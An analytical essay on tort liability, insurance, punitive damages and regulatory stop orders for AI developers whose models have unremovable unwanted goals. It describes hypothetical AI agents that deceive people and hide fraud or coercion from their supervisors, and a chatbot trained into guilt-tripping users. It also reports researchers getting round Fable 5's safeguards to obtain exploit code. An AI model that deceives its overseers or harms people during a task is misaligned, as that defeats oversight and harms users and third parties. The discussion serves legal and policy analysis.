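Ramakrishnan thinks negligence often gives a firm better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would ruin the firm, because the firm might escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care. Its lawyers can then tell its managers that better testing and safeguards offer some protection from bankruptcy, which they could not say under strict liability.

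In a second example of Ramakrishnan's, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The table shows the total cost of each programme to the developer and to society under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total | Society's total |
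|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Under negligence, if the court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer upgrades, because it can spend 50 and owe nothing, while the basic programme would cost it 60. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend 200 to avoid liability, so it would do better to stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

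Negligence therefore helps in this example only if the court sets a standard that the developer would rather meet than ignore. Ramakrishnan's developer has programmes that work, but where no known precaution reduces the harm, negligence helps only if courts count a smaller or more restricted release as care.

### Insurance

A legislature could make developers buy insurance in case they can't pay damages themselves. Weil suggests a requirement that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it bought a policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. The developer would then pay for the risk when it created the risk. In the worked example, a premium of 40 per unit would hold deployment to 6 units even if the developer had no assets.

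Insurers can also help reduce the risk. A researcher writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of an insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood. Because fire spreads, the insurer gains more than the individual owner does from making each house fire-resistant. Similarly, an insurer that covered all five developers with the same fault would save money on all of them by paying for research into a fix.

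Such an insurer is hard to find. Anthropic told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The warning was still in the amended IPO filing of 10 November, which several campaign groups cite in a lawsuit against Anthropic and its rivals (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

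Companies list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning in Anthropic's filing is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But insurance has already fallen short on much smaller sums. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Semafor reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the amount differed. A $1 trillion loss would be more than 3,000 times that amount.

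AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives two reasons for the gap. Insurers set prices from a long, stable record of past losses, which AI does not have, and an extreme loss could exceed any single insurer's capital and strain the larger firms that insure insurers. An unwanted goal makes both problems worse. Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, but every customer of a model relies on the same weights, so a single trigger could set off claims from all of them on the same day.

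Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes deciding whether a firm should pay regardless of fault by asking what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He argues against such liability for AI financial advisers, because a market crash hits all their clients at once and they can neither prevent it nor insure against it. The developer of a model with an unwanted goal is in a different position, even though it cannot remove the goal and may not be able to insure against it. An adviser does not cause the crash, whereas the developer can reduce the harm from its model at any time by running it less.

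AI Frontiers proposes raising more money by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors receive interest in ordinary years and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in capital from outside the insurance industry, but investors would still have to price a risk with no track record. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents to give insurers data to work from.

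Until such a market exists, a law that requires developers to insure against the worst case will amount to a ban, because no insurer will sell the cover. Legislators can instead require only as much cover as insurers will sell. Victims of ordinary accidents will then be paid, but the developer will still not bear the cost of a catastrophe.

### Harm that money cannot repair

A refund put PPI customers roughly back where they started. No payment from a developer can do that for someone who has died or whose private records have spread across the internet. But the prospect of paying can still deter the developer, so liability may save lives.

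Compensation gives a developer no reason to avoid a harm if nobody will be able to collect. Mills reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The developer would pay no damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone or closed the courts, though its managers have every other reason to avoid one.

Other harms have no legal remedy even when the courts are functioning and the developer can pay damages. Weil's examples include political disinformation, which harms an electorate without giving any one voter a claim. He also imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI feels pressure to move faster and releases something dangerous. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court would hold it liable for such an indirect effect.

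### Punitive damages for near misses

When a harm would be too large for the developer to pay for, Weil proposes charging the developer before it happens. A model with an unwanted goal may cause a small accident before it causes a large one. The victims of the small accident can sue while the developer is still solvent, and the court can add punitive damages (payments beyond the victims' losses) for the catastrophe the developer risked.

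He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

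This is an ingenious way to make a developer care about a disaster it could never pay for, and it suits a fault that nobody can repair, because the developer can avoid the charge by not deploying the system. But $2 billion is enough only if every such deployment leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, and *m* the chance that the deployment leads to a near miss for which the developer has to pay. For the developer to expect to pay the full *cH*, the award must be

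*cH* / *m*

If only one deployment in ten leads to such a case, the award must be $20 billion. If one in a hundred does, it must be $200 billion, which is more than the $190 billion in the earlier example, and the developer again can't pay. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if warning shots are unlikely.

He also acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do less to prevent large ones. When the problem is an unwanted goal, they could even make things worse. Training that hides the goal would reduce near misses, and therefore what the developer pays, without changing the risk of catastrophe.

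It is also hard to see where a jury would get a number like 0.2%. If one expert put the chance at 0.02% and another at 2%, the expected harm would range from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that anyone who regulates AI has to make such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes it after seeing how the system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can revise a rule based on a bad estimate, whereas a single bad estimate by a jury could bankrupt a company or leave it paying almost nothing.

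American law is an obstacle too. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the victims' losses, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. He wants courts or legislatures to drop that requirement where a developer has created an uninsurable risk.

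Ramakrishnan cites a modern standard under which a court can award punitive damages for consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk. A developer that found a dangerous goal in its model, could not remove it and released the model anyway might well meet that standard. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite a punitive award if it argued in its defense that it had been unable to reduce such a risk. Unfortunately, because the standard requires a known risk, it also gives developers another reason not to look for unwanted goals.

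### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits led several manufacturers to leave the market. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, but for many recognised injuries this is presumed if the symptoms began soon enough after vaccination. In return, manufacturers are largely protected from lawsuits over unavoidable side effects.

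The vaccine fund is the closest precedent for a product whose maker cannot remove a harmful trait. The bargain is reasonable because a regulator has already tested the vaccine, serious injuries are rare, and vaccination protects people who never pay for it. No one has established any of this for a model with an unwanted goal. The tax also gives manufacturers little reason to make their products safer, since a company that halved its injury rate would pay the same 75 cents.

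A fund for AI could correct that by charging developers according to risk. In the worked example, a levy of 40 per unit would lead the developer to deploy 6 units, just as strict liability does. If the levy fell to 20 once the developer adopted the new precaution, the developer would have as much reason to look for that precaution as it has under strict liability. The fund would also collect the money in advance, so a later bankruptcy would not leave victims with nothing. But whoever sets the levy has to know that 40 is the right amount. Weil doubts that a government could tax AI risk this way, because it is hard to tell how much each of a developer's decisions adds to the danger.

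The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American power companies have to pay for a nuclear accident and requires them to insure up to the limit. If one reactor's insurance runs out, the owners of all the others must contribute, so each has a reason to care how safely its competitors operate. The insurance and contributions would provide roughly $16 billion for a single accident. In effect, the public bears the risk of any damage above that amount.

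Ramakrishnan and two co-authors have suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil rejects it because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require it, while nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe. Limiting a developer's liability would therefore remove an incentive that no regulation could yet replace. A developer with $190 billion to lose and a 1% risk of ruin has an expected loss of $1.9 billion. A $16 billion limit would reduce that to $160 million.

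Removing the limit does not guarantee that the company can pay. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, which the operator could pay only with government support. Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring AI developers to contribute to a shared fund while leaving their liability unlimited. If five developers each contributed $20 billion, the fund would cover a tenth of victims' losses in a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the developer responsible could still lose all its remaining assets.

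## Duties of care and the decision to release

A developer that is liable only for negligence owes nothing for harm that reasonable care could not have prevented, unless a court finds that releasing the model was itself careless. In 2026, two American legal scholars disagreed about whether a court would find this. If it would not, a developer that cannot remove an unwanted goal from a model could release the model anyway, and the victims would bear the loss.

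### How a court finds a breach

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. The usual way to show a breach is to point to a precaution that the defendant could have taken and did not. The American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Let *B* be the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the accident it would have prevented, and *L* the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

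*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer could monitor its agents for $3 million a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of a $200 million accident from 4% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent an expected $6 million of harm a year, so a developer that goes without it is negligent. If the monitoring cost $10 million, going without it would be reasonable.

Scholars dispute this definition of negligence, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, and judges seldom give it to juries. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

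According to Lawfare, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Falling short of industry standards also counts heavily against a defendant.

In America, a developer that meets those standards may still be negligent. In 1932 Hand decided a case about tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few other tug owners supplied them. He still held the owners liable, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" (quoted in *Operational Agency*, 2026). English law gives professionals more protection. They are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts and that stands up to logical scrutiny.

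The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could have bought radios. When no precaution reduces a model's risk, the developer can prevent the harm only by not releasing the model, and a plaintiff can't point to a missing precaution like the radios. Under Hand's formula, it is never negligent to leave out a safety measure that costs money and prevents no harm.

### Weil's case against negligence

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) doubts that courts will count not building an AI system as a precaution. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he points out, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system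 at all when so little is known about making one safe.

He took the argument further in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript dated July 2026. He wrote that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", meaning behaviour that arises in training without anyone designing it. He argued that negligence "has no purchase" in those cases, because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan quotes both passages to dispute them.

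Weil's remedy is strict liability, and he helped design a narrow version of it, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no such precaution. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay once the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

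The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes. If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. Smaller accidents would stay under ordinary law, so even if a legislature passed the bill, courts would still have to decide whether releasing a model can be negligent.

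### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misread the law of negligence. Releasing a model despite a substantial risk that nobody can remove is both a choice about how much of an activity to carry out and, more naturally, a careless way of developing and releasing models. Even a court that calls it a choice about activity can find that the developer breached its duty by doing something it could not do without unreasonable danger to others.

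Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury consider such claims, partly because they doubt their own competence and partly because society tolerates certain risks. Few judges would let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer, more scenic route, even though the extra driving endangers a few more pedestrians. But society does not extend this tolerance to releasing an AI system that might do serious harm, even if the harm is hard to predict or prevent. If a model encouraged a child to kill himself, or stole from a stranger, Ramakrishnan expects that most judges would let the jury decide, and that the economists' distinction between care and activity would not matter to jurors.

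#### A drug that nobody should take

The strongest American authority for this view concerns Redux, an appetite suppressant sold by the drug company Wyeth. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in April 1996, with a prominent warning about pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Wyeth withdrew it in September 1997 after reports of damage to heart valves. Catherine Lance had taken it for several months that year. In 2004 doctors diagnosed her with pulmonary hypertension, and she died within a month.

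In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 2014 judgment, Saylor recounts that the mother of a woman who took Redux argued that the drug was so dangerous that Wyeth should never have sold it. She did not complain about the warning. Wyeth answered that patients could sue a drug company only over impurities and inadequate warnings.

Wyeth relied on a passage in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, about products that nobody can make safe "in the present state of human knowledge." Under it, a seller who prepares such a product properly and gives proper warnings is not strictly liable for the harm it does. The main example is the rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but was worth taking because the disease was always fatal.

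The same passage excuses a seller only if the product is useful enough to justify its risk, so it may not protect the developer of a model with an unwanted goal. The Pennsylvania court made a similar point, according to Bexis (2014), a defense lawyers' blog critical of the decision. The rule assumes that a drug does some group of patients more good than harm, so it does not settle a claim that the drug was too dangerous for everyone. The people who took the vaccine had also chosen the risk and stood to benefit, unlike the owner of a computer that an AI agent attacks.

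The court let the mother's claim go ahead. It held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is "so dangerous that it should not be taken by anyone", as the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014) put it soon afterwards. The judges described the duty as a continuum, along which a company may have to warn, then warn more strongly, and finally stop selling.

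*Lance* supports Ramakrishnan on the main point, that selling a product can itself be the breach. It helps less with a typical AI model, because a general-purpose model does useful work for millions of people and a plaintiff could rarely show that nobody should use it. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2014), the court also said that a claim would be harder if the FDA still approved the drug and doctors still prescribed it. Federal law may block some such claims, as the US Supreme Court found in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*. These regulatory limits matter less for AI, because American developers have no comparable approval to rely on.

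#### A cricket ground

Ramakrishnan's other main authority is an English case about danger to a passer-by. Miss Stone was standing outside her home when a cricket ball hit her. The batsman was almost 100 yards away, and the top of the fence was 17 feet above the pitch. A neighbour who lived closer to the ground remembered balls reaching his property only five or six times in 30 years, according to e-lawresources' *Bolton v Stone [1951] AC 850 House of Lords*.

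She lost because the risk was so small that a reasonable club could ignore it. But Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if nobody could play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it "should not be played there at all". According to a summary by Casebriefs, he thought a court should consider how likely the accident was and how serious it might be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent.

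Lord Reid's view differs from Hand's formula, under which an expensive precaution can excuse a large risk. He thought a club that could not afford a higher fence, or could not build one high enough, would have had to play somewhere else. A developer that cannot make its model safe is in much the same position. However, his remark was not needed to decide the case, and American courts do not have to follow it.

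Neither judgment held anyone liable for releasing a useful product that could not be made safer. Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows a court to treat a release as negligent. Weil's prediction that courts will seldom do so may still be right for smaller risks, which society might come to tolerate as it tolerates the risks of driving.

### What OpenAI pleaded

If Weil were right about the law, a developer's best defence would be that nobody could have prevented what its model did. Ramakrishnan looked for developers that had used this defence when sued over a model's dangerous behaviour and found none. The developers that were sued all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

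In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to do it. They also alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week so that it could release the model a day before a rival product from Google, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, overruled safety staff who had asked for more time.

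In November 2025 OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. It said it had built in safeguards and kept testing and updating the model afterwards. It also alleged that Adam Raine was already mentally ill, an allegation that bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death.

Both sides were therefore arguing about how long OpenAI tested, what the tests covered and who wanted more testing. These are ordinary questions about precautions, and a jury can decide them without knowing how to remove a tendency from a model's weights.

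The absence of an impossibility defence is some evidence of what defence lawyers expect a jury to accept, but not of how a judge would rule on it. Defendants also have reasons to avoid the defence even if it is sound. A company that says it could not control its product invites punitive damages and alarms its customers. A 2025 California law forbids defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The early lawsuits also mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users, and developers in those cases had plenty of known precautions to describe. The defence would be more tempting after an accident that every known precaution had failed to prevent.

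### One release, two readings

Suppose a model would be worth $2 billion to society, and that its developer would collect all of it. The model has an unwanted goal that nobody knows how to remove, and releasing it carries a 1% risk of $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society would expect to lose $3 billion from the release.

On Weil's reading of negligence, the court looks for a precaution the developer failed to take and finds none. The developer owes nothing if the catastrophe happens, so it releases the model and expects to gain $2 billion. Weil would therefore make the developer strictly liable. The developer would then expect to pay $5 billion in damages if it released the model, so it would not release it.

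On Ramakrishnan's reading, the court can treat withholding the model as the precaution. Withholding it costs $2 billion and prevents an expected $5 billion of harm, so releasing it is negligent. A developer that foresees this has the same reason not to release the model.

Both answers assume that the developer can pay. A developer with $190 billion, as in the earlier example, would expect to lose only $1.9 billion under either rule, so it would still expect to gain $100 million by releasing. Negligence does not solve the problem of bankruptcy here, because the developer can escape liability only by giving up the release.

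Negligence and strict liability have different results if the model is worth more than the harm it risks. If the model were worth $6 billion, releasing it would be reasonable on Ramakrishnan's reading, and the victims of a catastrophe would get nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would still release the model, but it would have to pay the victims of a catastrophe as far as it could.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. In the original example, the release is negligent only if that chance is above 0.4%, because 0.4% of $500 billion is $2 billion. Experts who agree about everything else could easily disagree about whether the chance is 0.2% or 1%. A jury would decide after the catastrophe, when it is hard to believe the risk ever looked small. The $2 billion is an estimate too, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against presuming that developers can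 accurately predict a model's benefits while their lawyers argue that nobody could have predicted the harm.

A developer also has more than two choices. Suppose it could reduce the risk to 0.1% by offering the model only to vetted customers for closely monitored work.

| | Value to society | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| Limited release | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
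| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limited release gives up $500 million of value and prevents $4.5 billion of expected harm. A court could require it even on Weil's narrow reading, because limited release is already an established practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given powerful models to selected users first, as Ramakrishnan describes. The disagreement therefore matters most when no limited release is safe enough.

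### If rivals would release anyway

A developer may argue that holding its model back would achieve nothing because a competitor is about to release a similar one. The strength of this argument depends on how the risks from the two models combine.

Suppose both models learned the same goal from similar training, and the same event would trigger either one, causing the same $500 billion of damage. If the rival releases its model, the risk is 1% whatever the first developer does. Holding back would prevent no harm, so the first developer's release is not negligent under Hand's formula.

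Now suppose the two models fail independently. With both on the market, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The first developer's release adds 0.99 percentage points, or $4.95 billion of expected harm. The release may add much less than $2 billion of value, because customers could have used the rival's model. If it adds only $200 million, the case for holding back is stronger than it was without the rival.

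So a developer would have to show that its own release added little to the danger, not just that a rival would have gone ahead. That would be difficult to prove, and if courts accepted the argument too readily, every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Hand's judgment against the tug owners gives courts reason to be wary.

Rivals' releases strengthen Ramakrishnan's case for releasing models that can find security flaws, because attackers can then get such models anyway. This reasoning applies to an ability that people can use for good or ill, but not to an unwanted goal, which gives defenders nothing useful.

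Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its own model causes, whatever its rivals have released. Rivals that face the same rule also have less reason to release. But a rival abroad may be out of reach of American courts, and Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve this. He writes that a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments would help, though it may not be feasible.

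### A regulator's version of the duty

A regulator can enforce a duty of care while a product is still on sale, whereas a court considers one only after someone has suffered harm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has done this since July 2023 through its Consumer Duty, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers".

Banks, insurers and other financial firms have to design each product for a defined group of customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and regularly review whether the product still serves them. A firm that finds a problem must take appropriate action to reduce the harm and prevent more of it, for example by changing the product, selling it to fewer people or letting existing customers leave without charge. If none of this would make the product serve its customers, the firm has to stop selling it to them. It can't keep selling a harmful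 product just because it doesn't know how to improve it.

The FCA applied similar fair-value rules to gap insurance, which covers part of the loss when an insurer writes off a car. According to the FCA, only 6% of what customers paid in premiums was paid out in claims. In February 2024 several insurers agreed to stop selling the product until they could show that it was worth the price. They at least knew how to improve it, since they could cut the large commissions they paid to sellers.

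Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA judges a firm by what a prudent firm would have done, so customers may still lose money on an investment whose risks they understood. The duty protects only customers, so a version for AI would also have to cover other people whom a model might harm. A regulator would need some way to measure that harm before it became serious.

### What a duty of care can require

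A developer's duty of care covers much more than the decision to release a model. The developer can also be negligent in how it tests the model, monitors it, protects its weights from theft or uses it internally. Product liability, the law specific to defective goods, may not apply when a company has sold nothing. It also usually requires a defect, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a defect in an AI system may be impossible to identify.

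Under *Lance*, a company is responsible for what it should have known as well as for what it knew. A developer that skips an affordable test can therefore be negligent even if it never learns of the goal the test would have found. Likewise, if three more months of testing would cost $50 million and prevent an expected $200 million of harm, releasing the product without that testing is negligent.

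A plaintiff who shows that the developer should have run another test still has to prove that the test would have found the fault and that the developer would then have acted differently. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace the cause of an injury through a model's weights. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. If the careless act was the release itself, causation is much easier to prove, because the model could not have injured the plaintiff without being released.

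Ramakrishnan also wants courts to let a jury infer negligence from a model's behaviour alone when it clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. A stricter version would make the developer prove it had been careful. This would bring negligence close to strict liability for the worst behaviour, while leaving developers a defence if they had done everything they reasonably could.

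The duty would not cover some harms. American negligence law mostly covers injury to people and damage to property, and purely financial or emotional harm only in limited situations. If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate legal wrong if a person did it.

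A court cannot require a developer to use a repair that nobody has invented, but treating the release as the breach gives the developer a reason to look for one. Suppose, in the $2 billion example, that a new training method would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. Under Weil's reading of negligence, the developer could already release the model without liability, so the method would earn it nothing. Under Ramakrishnan's reading, the method would make a negligent release reasonable, and would be worth up to $2 billion to a developer that had been holding the model back.

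## Bans, recalls and orders to stop

Courts normally judge a release careless after the model has hurt someone. Legislators and regulators can act earlier by banning a product, requiring a recall or issuing a stop order, which tells a firm to stop selling, running or developing it. A developer that cannot remove an unwanted goal from a model can still obey a stop order, because it can switch the model off without understanding why it misbehaves. But switching it off also ends everything useful the model did, so lawmakers usually try to ban only the harmful part.

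### When a ban on a feature becomes a ban on the product

Denmark could limit trans fat without taking biscuits off sale because bakers could use another fat. An AI developer may not be able to make a similar substitution when training has spread an ability through a model's weights.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material and took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Most large companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

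The EU now bans the sale of apps built to undress people in photographs, which could not exist without the banned feature. The ban also covers a general image generator if its provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes.

The provider of a general image generator does not have to remove the ability to make the banned images from the model's weights. The introduction to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says the ban should not stop providers from developing this technical capability. It suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and restricting use. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and can be shown to prevent the images or make them sufficiently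 unlikely.

A provider can therefore comply even if nobody knows how to remove the generator's ability to make these images. But if the best known safeguards still let too many through, the provider has to keep the whole generator off the European market.

Legislators could write a similar rule for AI agents, banning the sale of any agent that foreseeably and repeatedly breaks into other people's computers unless the developer has adequate safeguards. That would be much better than a flat ban on unwanted goals, because a developer would know how to start complying. It still wouldn't cover a goal that affects the agent's behavior only rarely, or only outside tests, because nobody could show beforehand that the harm was foreseeable and repeatable.

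Even a straightforward product ban needs enforcement. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after its ban on AI nudification took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The report appeared on 3 December, when the ban was a day old, so it is little evidence of how well enforcement will work.

#### Manipulation that nobody intended

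Another part of the AI Act comes closer to banning an unwanted goal. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, in the wording Inside Privacy quotes. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

Because the ban covers effects, a firm can break it without meaning to manipulate anyone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines make an exception where the result is incidental and the firm took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. The Act's *Recital 29* also makes allowance for distortion caused by factors outside the system that the firm could not control. A tendency in the weights is inside the system, so a developer could not easily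 rely on that recital.

Suppose training that rewarded longer conversations has taught a companion chatbot to make lonely users feel guilty about leaving, though nobody at the developer wanted this. When the first user suffers serious psychological harm, the developer may be able to call the result incidental. That excuse becomes much weaker once the developer's own tests show that the chatbot regularly makes users feel guilty. A developer that can neither train the tendency away nor block it has to take the chatbot off the European market.

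Few cases are likely to be that clear. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the threshold is high and partly subjective, and the guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The ban would probably not cover a model that flatters everyone a little, or one that merely makes things up, if the firm had warned users that it might do so.

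### How an order about some users stopped a model for everyone

A stop order aimed at one group of customers can also end up affecting all of them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in America and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying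 Fable 5* (2026).

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders cannot easily check the government's account either. According to the law professor Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

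Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

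Anthropic satisfied the government with a safeguard outside the model and did not have to remove the model's knowledge of software vulnerabilities. This worked because the complaint concerned what users could ask the model to do. A classifier that screens requests would do much less against an agent that starts an attack while carrying out an innocent task, so the developer would also need safeguards that check the agent's actions.

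The order affected Americans it was not meant to cover because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Before restricting a model to certain people or tasks, an official should ask whether the developer can identify them. If the danger allows, giving the developer a few weeks to build a way to do so could keep the order from affecting anyone else.

### Recalls when there is no repair

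American vehicle law provides for defects that cannot be repaired. A carmaker that recalls a vehicle for a safety defect may choose to repair it, replace it or refund its price, less an allowance for depreciation. If the carmaker chooses repair but cannot do it adequately within a reasonable time, it must offer a replacement or a refund.

A recall can also leave the product in use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autosteer, a feature that helps to steer them. As Perez describes, Tesla sent the cars a software update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed in service. An AI developer could similarly respond to a recall by adding safeguards to a model that it runs on its own computers.

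Sometimes a firm can only partly repair its product, as with Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company had sold roughly 475,000 two-litre diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen could easily have deleted the software, but the cars would still not have been both clean and as good to drive as buyers expected. In the 2016 settlement, the American authorities accepted that no practical engineering solution would bring the cars up to their original standard without harming how they worked and taking unacceptably long.

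Volkswagen therefore had to offer to buy the cars back. Owners could instead keep them and, once regulators had approved a modification, have them modified to pollute less, though not enough to meet the original standard. The settlement required Volkswagen to buy back or modify at least 85% of the cars by mid-2019 and charged it for any shortfall. According to the FTC's final report in 2020, over 86% of the people who completed a claim had returned their car or ended their lease early.

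The settlement suits a fault that a firm can reduce but not remove, because it combined a partial repair with a way for customers to return the product and a target that officials could count. An AI developer could likewise offer refunds to customers who do not want a model with a known fault. But a car's owner also decides whether the car keeps polluting, while the people an AI agent harms may have no say in the choice between a refund and a partial repair. To protect them, the developer has to switch the model off or make it safe enough.

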